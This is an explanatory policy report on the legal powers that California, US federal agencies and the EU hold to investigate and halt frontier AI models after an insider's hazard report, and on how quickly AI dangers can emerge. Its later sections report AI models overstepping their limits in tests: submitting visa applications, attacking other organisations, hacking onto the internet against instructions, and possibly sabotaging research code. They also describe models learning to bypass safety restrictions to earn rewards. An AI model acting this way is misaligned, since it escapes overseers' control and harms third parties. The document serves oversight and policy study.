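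In California, an injunction that forbids an act, such as releasing a model, normally stays in force during an appeal, while one that compels an act, such as building a filter, is normally on hold until the appeal ends. A lawyer who needs an order to take effect quickly would therefore ask the judge to forbid the release and leave the company to decide how to make the model safe.

### The 2025 agreement with OpenAI

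OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charitable assets. When it restructured in October 2025, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Both officials obtained commitments in return for not opposing the plan.

Under those commitments, directors of the for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The nonprofit board's safety and security committee can require protective measures, including halting a release, even when the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's.

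The agreement gives the committee something close to a halt order, which it can use without proving anything to a judge. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure. If an OpenAI engineer wrote to the Attorney General, the office could contact the committee the same day, remind it of the commitments and ask what it intended to do. If the committee decided that the model was safe enough, the Attorney General would again have to look for grounds to sue. The agreement would not help an engineer at Anthropic or Google, because it binds only OpenAI.

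### What the newer laws add

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) compares SB 53 with Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. All three require frontier developers to report certain safety incidents, but none specifies what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. An investigator might therefore arrive after the developer has deleted the logs needed to determine what happened.

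Illinois adds an annual independent audit for the largest developers. An auditor could find a missing safeguard without an insider's help, but a yearly visit has only about an 8% chance of falling within a particular 30-day period. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois act to securities regulation, because the act makes companies disclose their safety practices and doesn't, on its face, let the state decide which models are good or bad.

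New York's legislature originally went further than California's. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised New York's RAISE bill for requiring companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. According to her office, the act takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. That office's duties include assessing large developers, so a hazard report might at least reach someone who already knows the company. The state can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the announced remedies don't include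 halt orders.

California's legislature passed two more bills in August 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions a new Californian process for validating AI auditors, apparently in reference to these bills. A list of validated auditors could help the Attorney General find a competent tester faster, but validation alone wouldn't give the tester access to the company's systems or let anyone stop a release.

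The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passes it, would let more people safely warn a federal agency. The bill senators introduced in 2025 covers independent contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the danger falls below California's catastrophic-risk threshold. But its remedies are for workers who suffer retaliation, and it gives no agency a new power over the model. According to LawAI, no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, so the officials who receive the new reports would face the same shortage of powers. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, were still urging Congress to take decisive action in December.

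### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, accepts reports from anyone but has no duty to act on any particular report. If it opens an investigation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and can require documents, written answers and testimony. It can also order companies to file special reports about their business, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. A company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow a civil investigative demand, and if the company still refuses to comply, the agency has to go to court to enforce it.

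The FTC can act against deceptive and unfair practices, and deception is the more promising route for a hazard report. If a developer tells customers that its model blocks requests for help with biological weapons, and an insider shows that the filter doesn't exist, the FTC has a fairly ordinary case about a false claim. Public safety pledges give it more claims to check. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) adds that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them.

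The FTC has more difficulty acting against a company that made no promises, because it must then prove unfairness. It has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The victims of a biological attack may never have used the model, and the company could argue that Congress had a different kind of injury in mind. Before an attack, the FTC would also have to show that injury is "likely", which is again difficult when the harm would be very large but the chance of it is small.

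The FTC can ask a federal court for an injunction when it has reason to believe that a company is violating the law or is about to, so it could try to block a model's release in advance. The court weighs the agency's chance of winning and the competing interests, and many courts have treated this test as easier to meet than the usual preliminary injunction test from *Winter*. The FTC would have much less to base a case on during training or internal deployment, when the company may have no customers for the model and may have said nothing about it in public.

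### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI. Five days later it demanded that AI companies immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. The demand came after Anthropic admitted that a test model had submitted visa applications to the State Department. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, published the full statement, which calls the process "not optional". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the demand as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

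The task force's press statement cites no statute and sets no penalty. It appeals to national security and to commitments the companies made in September in a one-page accord with the White House. Crowell & Moring describe the accord as voluntary. A federal agency generally needs authority from Congress to impose a new duty on private companies, and usually has to publish a proposed rule and take comments before the duty becomes binding. The press statement doesn't provide that authority or meet those rulemaking requirements.

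Later events support the view that the demand had no legal force of its own. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October and discussed no new laws or rules there. Two days later, its chair, Jay Clayton, said that Americans wanted the government to be the "cop on the beat", but MeriTalk (2026) reported that the task force was still only considering mandatory reporting. The 120 days end on 12 February 2027 if counted from the charter's adoption.

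By early December the administration was still relying on promises from AI companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of 2026. They also committed to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. An auditor with access to the systems could help an insider by checking her claim, but the company would be hiring that auditor, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

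Companies still have reasons to comply. The federal government is a large customer, and the officials who lead the task force have powers through their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson, for example, chairs the FTC. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, another of the leaders, said the government wouldn't "just sit around" until companies reported on themselves, and pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. Product liability mostly compensates people after an injury, though the prospect of paying may make a company more careful.

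An insider could probably write to the task force with some protection under California law, because SB 53 covers reports to "a federal authority" without specifying which. Stan reports that Emil Michael, a defence official, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches and other problems. That system is for AI companies, so an engineer whose managers had decided not to report something would need a way to report it without going through them.

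Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can also voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to Pillsbury, a law firm. Officials could then test an insider's claim directly instead of relying on the company's documents. But the order concerns advanced cyber capabilities, so a missing biology filter might fall outside it. It also creates no mandatory licensing or clearance, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the system "de facto" licensing, and points out that the government hadn't published the framework by mid-October. Companies may feel unable to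 refuse a request that they could lawfully refuse. That pressure could delay a dangerous release, but an insider can't know whether officials will make the request.

A President could strengthen the legal basis for reporting without waiting for Congress. In 2023, the Biden administration issued an order requiring developers of the largest models to report to the government, using the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial resources for national defence. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A similar order could make companies disclose their test results, but the power to collect information doesn't include the power to stop a model.

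Federal prosecutors have stronger tools, including search warrants, if they have probable cause to believe that someone committed a crime, but releasing a risky model may not be a crime. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November 2026. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says that it will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement, with an emphasis on the misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters.

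The new group also takes over the work of a Justice Department team set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If California tried to delay a release that the federal government wanted, it might have to fight both the company and the Justice Department.

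### Export controls on a released model

The Commerce Department can act without first persuading a judge. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern the transfer of American goods, software and technology to other countries. Model weights can count as software or technology. In January 2025 the bureau issued a rule specifically controlling the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the department announced that May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

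The bureau can act against a particular company without issuing a general rule. It can send an "is informed" letter telling the company that it needs a licence for certain exports because of a risk that they will support weapons programmes or specified military uses. The company must then stop those exports until it has a licence. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Congress exempted most decisions under the export-control statute from the usual requirements for public comment and court review, so the bureau can act quickly and a company has few ways to challenge it.

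These export controls can apply inside a company's own offices, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. If the bureau required a licence for a model's weights, the developer might have to deny some of its own engineers access to them. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, so this could slow training or internal deployment considerably.

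Models that customers use over the internet are a harder case because the weights stay on the company's servers. The bureau has generally not treated remote use of software as an export of the software. Other parts of the regulations restrict Americans from supporting certain foreign weapons and military intelligence work, and these restrictions can cover services. If officials required a licence for foreign use, a company that couldn't reliably identify its foreign users might have to withdraw the model from everyone. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 raised this issue in practice.

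The export regulations exempt published information, so they generally don't cover a model's weights once a company has published them for anyone to download. The bureau also couldn't recall the copies. Blocking publication in advance might violate the First Amendment. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so nobody knows how a court would treat model weights.

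Export control is quick but poorly suited to the engineer's problem, because it deals with foreign access and an American could misuse the unfiltered model just as easily. Officials could use her report only by connecting the missing filter to a foreign weapons programme or another purpose covered by the regulations. If they stretched the law to cover a domestic danger, they might succeed for a few weeks, which could be long enough to install a filter. But they would also set a precedent for stopping models on grounds that the company couldn't easily contest.

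### Powers at each stage

None of the authorities in the table has a legal duty to investigate an employee's hazard report within a fixed time.

| Authority | What it can demand | Training | Internal deployment | Release or continued supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's OES | The incident reports and risk summaries that SB 53 requires | No halt power | No halt power | No halt power |
| California's Attorney General | Documents and testimony by subpoena | Can ask a court for an order, on untested grounds | Can ask a court; strongest if the company is breaking its own framework | Can ask a court before or after release |
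| OpenAI's safety committee, under the 2025 agreement | Information from inside OpenAI | Can require protective measures | Can require protective measures | Can halt a release |
| Illinois, under SB 315 | Incident reports, published frameworks and annual audits | No halt power in the act | No halt power in the act | No halt power in the act |
| New York, under the RAISE Act from 2027 | Incident reports and published frameworks | Penalties only | Penalties only | Penalties only |
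| FTC | Documents, written answers, testimony and special reports | Little reach without a false claim or injury to consumers | Little reach without a false claim or injury to consumers | Can ask a court for an order if the company is deceiving or unfairly harming consumers |
| Super Intelligence Force | Incident reports, with no stated penalty for refusal | Can only make requests | Can only make requests | Can only make requests |
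| Commerce Department | Export records and licence applications | Can restrict foreign staff's access to controlled technology | Can restrict foreign staff's access to controlled technology | Can require a licence for exports, but can't recall published weights |

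## What can the European Union do with a report about an AI developer?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can act against a developer without first persuading a judge. Article 88 of the 2024 *EU AI Act* makes the Commission the sole supervisor of companies that supply general-purpose AI models, a role it carries out through its AI Office. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, so a model covered by that law would normally fall into this category once it went on sale in the EU, wherever the developer is based.

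### Sending a report to Brussels

The AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. Insiders can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and can answer follow-up questions through it. Article 87 of the act, which extends the legal protections of the EU Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements, took effect on 2 August 2026, the day the Commission's enforcement powers began. For the channel's first eight months, insiders could rely on the directive only if their report also concerned another EU law that it already covered, such as product safety.

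The directive protects more people than SB 53, including contractors, former employees and job applicants. They need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true, and they can report a breach that hasn't happened yet but very likely will. The report must concern a breach, whereas SB 53 also protects some reports of danger alone. This difference matters less for the largest models, because Article 55 of the act requires their providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. An engineer who reports that a model has no filter for biological weapons is probably reporting a breach as well as a danger.

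An engineer in California who reports only to the AI Office may have no protection under either the directive or SB 53. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, and a California court wouldn't normally apply Irish or French employment law to a dismissal in San Francisco. SB 53 doesn't protect reports to the EU. A colleague in the company's Dublin office who sent the same report would be protected.

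The directive's deadlines for acknowledging a report and giving feedback are addressed to national authorities, so it isn't clear that they bind the AI Office. An insider's report also has no formal place in the enforcement procedure. Companies that build products on someone else's model, by contrast, can lodge a complaint under Article 89, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. If the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear them before it closes the case without a fine, a right that insiders don't have.

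### From an alert to a recall

The act sets out a series of powers, and the Commission can use most of them in whatever order suits the case.

A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert doesn't bind the company, and the office can decide not to act on it. The office can also act without an alert, so an insider's letter could lead straight to a request for information.

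Such a request can cover a company's safety documentation and anything else the European Commission needs to assess compliance. Under the Commission's text of *Article 91*, each request sets its own deadline, and the company "shall supply" the information. It is not entirely clear how binding this is. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* distinguishes "simple" requests, which companies may ignore, from requests by formal decision, but it applies that distinction to AI systems (the products built on models), not to the models themselves.

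The next power, evaluating the model itself, is the most useful one for checking an insider's claim. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* lets the AI Office do this if the company's information is insufficient or if the office is investigating systemic risk. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't need the Board's approval. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the detailed procedure, lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it and every level of access that employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the testers do.

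*Article 93* then allows the European Commission to request changes. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Oddly, the text doesn't set that condition for the stronger request to restrict a model's supply, withdraw it or recall it. That request only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would still have to show that such a drastic step was proportionate, and the obvious way would be an evaluation.

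The Commission can fine a company that refuses such a request. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, far more than California's $1 million. But the fine comes after the refusal, and the model could stay on sale in the meantime.

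| Step | Trigger | Deadline | Does it bind the company at once? | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel's alert (Article 90) | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level | None | No | Nothing to refuse |
| Request for information (91) | The Commission needs information to assess compliance | Set in each request | Yes, under the wording of the article | Possible fine, also for misleading answers |
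| Evaluation (92) | Insufficient information, or an inquiry into systemic risk | Set in each access decision | Yes | Possible fine |
| Request to mitigate, restrict, withdraw or recall (93) | Serious concern after an evaluation for mitigation; "necessary and appropriate" for the rest | None fixed | Yes, in effect, because refusal is punishable | Possible fine |
| Interim measure (implementing regulation) | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | None fixed | Yes | No fine specifically for this |
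| Fine (101) | Intentional or negligent breach, or refusal of an earlier step | At least 21 days for the company to answer; five years for the Commission to act | Yes, unless a court suspends it | Collection through national courts |

### The company's right to answer, and interim measures

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product inspections. The Commission must state its exact reasons for a measure and normally give the provider at least 10 working days to respond before adopting it. If health, safety or another public interest makes the matter too urgent to wait, the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards, but it must then review the measure promptly.

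Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for written observations. The company can also ask to see the Commission's file, and it can ask for more time whenever the Commission sets a deadline.

Access to the file could reveal an insider's identity. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the documents without redactions, but they are not allowed to show them to the company. The European Commission's rules treat anyone who supplied documents voluntarily as having agreed to this. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases if disclosure would do more harm than good, and the Whistleblower Directive separately protects the identity of people who report breaches. Nobody has yet tested how the two sets of rules apply together.

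The implementing regulation also contains the nearest European equivalent of an interim order. Before it opens proceedings for a fine, the Commission can order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

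The Commission's power to order interim measures may also be open to legal challenge. The AI Act authorised the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that lead to fines, but its articles on general-purpose models don't mention interim measures, although the EU's laws on large online platforms do. A company could therefore argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the legislators hadn't granted. The Commission might reply that an urgent measure is part of running proceedings properly, but the company's argument looks serious enough to make a cautious official hesitate. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an interim measure among the acts that lead to a fine, so the Commission would probably want to make a formal Article 93 request at the same time.

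A company that challenged an interim measure would have to obey it while the case was pending, unless the EU's General Court suspended the measure. The court usually requires proof of serious and irreparable harm to do so, and it rarely accepts lost revenue as irreparable.

In its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA Europe objected to the draft procedure and asked for stronger rights of defence and better protection of models' security. The security concern has some merit, because if the Commission or its experts held a copy of a frontier model's weights, that copy could also be stolen.

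### Models that nobody sells yet

The act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Under recital 97, part of the act's explanatory introduction, the rules shouldn't cover models used "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities" before they reach the market (quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act*, 2024).

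Internal deployment is harder to classify. A developer that has used a new model for six months to write code for its products is doing more than research. Recital 97 also exempts purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but under the next sentence, models with systemic risk are "always" subject to the relevant duties. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, and this duty can arise before training ends.

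These passages suggest that some duties begin early, but a court could read them more narrowly and require a company to deal with risks from development only once it decides to sell the model.

The dispute became practical after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked other organisations during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the act, argued that the rules don't apply during research, testing or development. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the Commission could enforce the act "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affected the EU market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. An unnamed Commission official, cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said more precisely that the Commission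 won't apply the rules during testing, but that the act becomes applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts think the act doesn't apply to these incidents, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers dispute how far it reaches.

Even if the Commission wins that argument, its reading would do little to prevent harm. If an insider had warned the AI Office a month before one of these tests that the test environment wasn't secure, the rules, by the official's account, wouldn't have applied until an agent got out and caused trouble in Europe. The Commission has a better case when the model being tested is already on sale, because the provider then has continuing duties to manage the model's risks.

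The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025, covers more of the development process. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They also promise to assess risks at set points before release, protect the model's weights, and report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. That could give an authority much earlier notice of a theft than SB 53 does. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy company culture is that the company does not retaliate against workers who warn authorities about systemic risks. An engineer in California could at least quote this to her employer.

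OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused in 2025. Signing helps a company show that it complies with the act, but breaking a promise in the Code isn't automatically an infringement. A voluntary code also can't give the Commission powers that the act doesn't. The AI Office may therefore learn about a danger during training or internal deployment and have no clear power to stop it.

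### What the Commission has done since August

Before its new powers took effect, the European Commission said that informal compliance dialogues, which it had been holding with developers for a year, would remain "a first tool of choice". It said it might use the powers where dialogue wasn't enough.

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week.) In one set of requests, the Commission asked leading developers about safety, security, external testing and how they monitor models on the market. It sent the other set to more than 30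 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. The letters were titled "Simple request for information".

In September a spokesman said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control, and pointed out that the Commission could restrict or recall them in extreme cases. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) adds that the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing models.

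Reports in October named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the matter as an investigation. These requests were probably the August letters or a follow-up to them, because they covered the same subjects. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, recounted the requests to Portuguese journalists and mentioned one round in August and another on 6 November.

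In the November round, the Commission sent questions only to OpenAI and Anthropic. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission had by then held its powers for 96 days and was still finding out what had happened. Virkkunen said that opening investigations was also possible, which implies that the Commission hadn't yet opened a formal one.

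None of the requests has been publicly traced to an insider. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said companies had reported incidents, as the act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She also said the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. An insider could still have helped prompt a request without the public knowing, because the Commission would have to keep that person's identity confidential. But if the Commission was learning about attacks from the press, it probably didn't have many well-placed sources inside the companies.

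In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Benifei doubted that the AI Office had enough staff. It employs about 125 people, who have many duties besides examining frontier models.

Lack of access may be a bigger obstacle than lack of staff. The New Indian Express reports that the EU took months to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, following American export control orders. The Commission can fine a company for withholding access, but it can't easily do so when the company is obeying its own government.

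### A release in 30 days

Suppose the engineer from the earlier example writes to the AI Office on day 10 and her employer plans to sell the model in Europe on day 30. The act and the implementing regulation set few exact durations, so the dates here are guesses.

If the office takes the steps one at a time, it might read her letter on day 12 and give the company two weeks to answer questions. The company sends a vague answer on day 26. The office consults the Board and, on day 30, requests access within a week. Its testers get access on day 37 and confirm by day 39 that the filter is missing. The company then has 10 working days to respond, so the Commission could request a withdrawal on about day 53, more than three weeks after the release. A fine would come much later. Even if the Commission had sent preliminary findings on the day she wrote, the company could have taken until day 31 to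 answer them.

Officials could save a lot of this time without a change in the law. Because the office would be investigating a systemic risk, it could skip the written questions and go straight to an evaluation. It could consult the Board in writing, and would have to, because the Board met on 18 November and expected to meet next in early March. It could appoint members of the scientific panel as testers without a selection procedure. If it requested access on day 14 with a three-day deadline, testers might confirm the gap by day 19, and the Commission could order an interim measure by about day 22 and hear the company afterwards. The Commission would have to move unusually fast, because its formal decisions normally pass through several departments.

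The Commission's case is weakest on whether the company has infringed the act. On day 22 the company hasn't sold the model, and it can say that it always meant to add the filter before release. If the act's duties begin only with the sale, the company hasn't infringed them yet. The Commission could answer that a power to keep models off the market must be usable before they get there. But the clause granting that power would also make sense for a model already on sale, so its wording doesn't settle whether the duties begin earlier.

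The office may do better to call the company on day 12. The act lets the office start a "structured dialogue" before requesting a measure, and the Commission can make any commitment the company offers there legally binding. If the company intends to add the filter, it loses little by promising to do so before release, and a refusal would give the Commission better evidence for an interim measure.

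A commitment could also cover releases outside the EU, which the Commission's order can't. Under the order alone, the company could release the unfiltered model in America on day 30, and a pathogen that someone made there with its help could still reach Europe. A company that has to build the filter for its European customers has little reason to leave it out for everyone else.

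## How fast can an AI danger arrive, and can it be undone?

In the engineer's case, the European Commission would need about three weeks to issue an order by its fastest route. That would be far too slow to stop an AI agent that is already attacking another company, but fast enough to address a flaw that a developer has left in place for a year. The time an authority has to act depends on the danger, and the release date is only a rough guide to it.

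### How often developers release new models

The leading developers release a major model about every two or three months. The gaps between releases in the table are based on dates compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, except for the date of the latest Fable model, which is from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Developer | Releases counted | Period | Average gap |
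|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Seven versions, GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | August 2025 – July 2026 | 56 days |
| Anthropic | Five versions, Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 | November 2025 – July 2026 | About 60 days |
| Anthropic | Three versions, Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 | June – November 2026 | About 77 days |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | November 2025 – February 2026 | 93 days |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash | May – July 2026 | 63 days |

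Some gaps were much shorter than these averages. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each came out 28 days after the previous version. In 2026, OpenAI introduced new models on 22 September, 29 September and 26 October. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*.

More releases don't necessarily mean more danger. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, wrote in November that Google was still speeding up its releases, but found Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, only slightly more capable than Gemini 4 Carbon. The investor Tunguz, using the same company's data, found no upward trend in the major developers' release rate since November 2025. Large improvements came about every three and a half months.

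Epoch AI has also measured how long models hold the lead on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leading model kept it for about seven weeks.

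Counting all 17 changes of leader makes the race between companies look slightly faster than it is, because some happened within one company, as when OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook its own o3-pro. Globaïa, which charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between companies from March 2023 to November 2026. Epoch also counts a change of leader however small the increase in score, so measurement error could explain some of the changes.

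The seven weeks that a typical leading model spends at the top give some idea of what a company could lose by waiting. If an authority held the model back for 90 days, the upper limit of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short inquiries in 2025, it would miss that whole period. The company would have a strong reason to fight the order, and fighting it would add to the delay. Seven weeks is not a deadline for regulators, though, because a model doesn't become more dangerous when a new one takes the lead.

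### Dangers that begin before release

The release date is even less useful when the danger begins inside the company. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* says this period usually lasts months. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

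OpenAI kept one model internal for at least two months after announcing that the model had disproved a mathematical conjecture. The model was built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use exposed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

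In one of those failures, the model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that such incidents are like a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people on the ground.

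An unreleased model can endanger people outside the company without escaping. A malicious employee could use a version with no safety filters to plan a cyberattack, or could give the model's weights to a foreign government. The model could also damage later models. Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026. Transformer points out that a capable enough model could quietly sabotage the code that researchers use for experiments. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of release because it influences which models a company later sells, and when. An order blocking one model's release wouldn't correct a fault that the model had already introduced into the next one.

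External safety tests may also finish late. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one company said its external tests had finished before broad internal deployment, and another said its tests had finished afterwards. A third had completed the external tests for hacking and some kinds of deceptive behaviour beforehand, but apparently not all the others. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that, without systematic testing before internal use, companies will tend to discover weaknesses only after something fails. It acknowledges that this is partly speculation, because outsiders can see so little.

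The danger can start even earlier, during training and testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines a research stage, before internal deployment, that includes training and tests in isolated environments. Under this definition, the test from which agents broke into Hugging Face was part of the research stage. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access.

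In November 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, and that some employees doubted whether the companies could control them. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't automatically make it safe, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Axios drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. But Inc. Russia rightly cautions that nobody outside can yet judge the scale of the threat, because the companies haven't disclosed what these models can do.

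### How long different dangers leave

AI dangers differ in how long an authority has to act and in how much of the harm an order can still undo. The times in this table are rough.

| Danger | Time left | What an order can still do | What no order can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safeguard missing from several models in a row | Months | Require it in current and future models | Misuse that has already happened |
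| A planned release on the company's own servers | Weeks | Delay the release, or withdraw the model later | Dangerous answers that users have saved |
| An agent already acting outside its limits | Hours or days | Stop it, if it runs on computers the developer controls | Secrets it has leaked and some of the damage elsewhere |
| Copied or published weights | None once copies are out of reach | Stop the developer from distributing more | The existing copies |

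Slow authorities can still do some good when model after model lacks the same safeguard. If a developer releases a new version every 56 days, three versions will come out during a 180-day investigation, but the findings could make the fourth safer. Some weaknesses probably last this long because they come from the way companies train models. For example, Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* describes how advanced models, which developers reward for passing tests, can learn to earn the reward by bypassing their safety restrictions. A new version trained in the same way could easily have the same fault.

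A planned release usually leaves regulators only weeks to act, but companies can postpone it. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released smaller versions first and the full one that November, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

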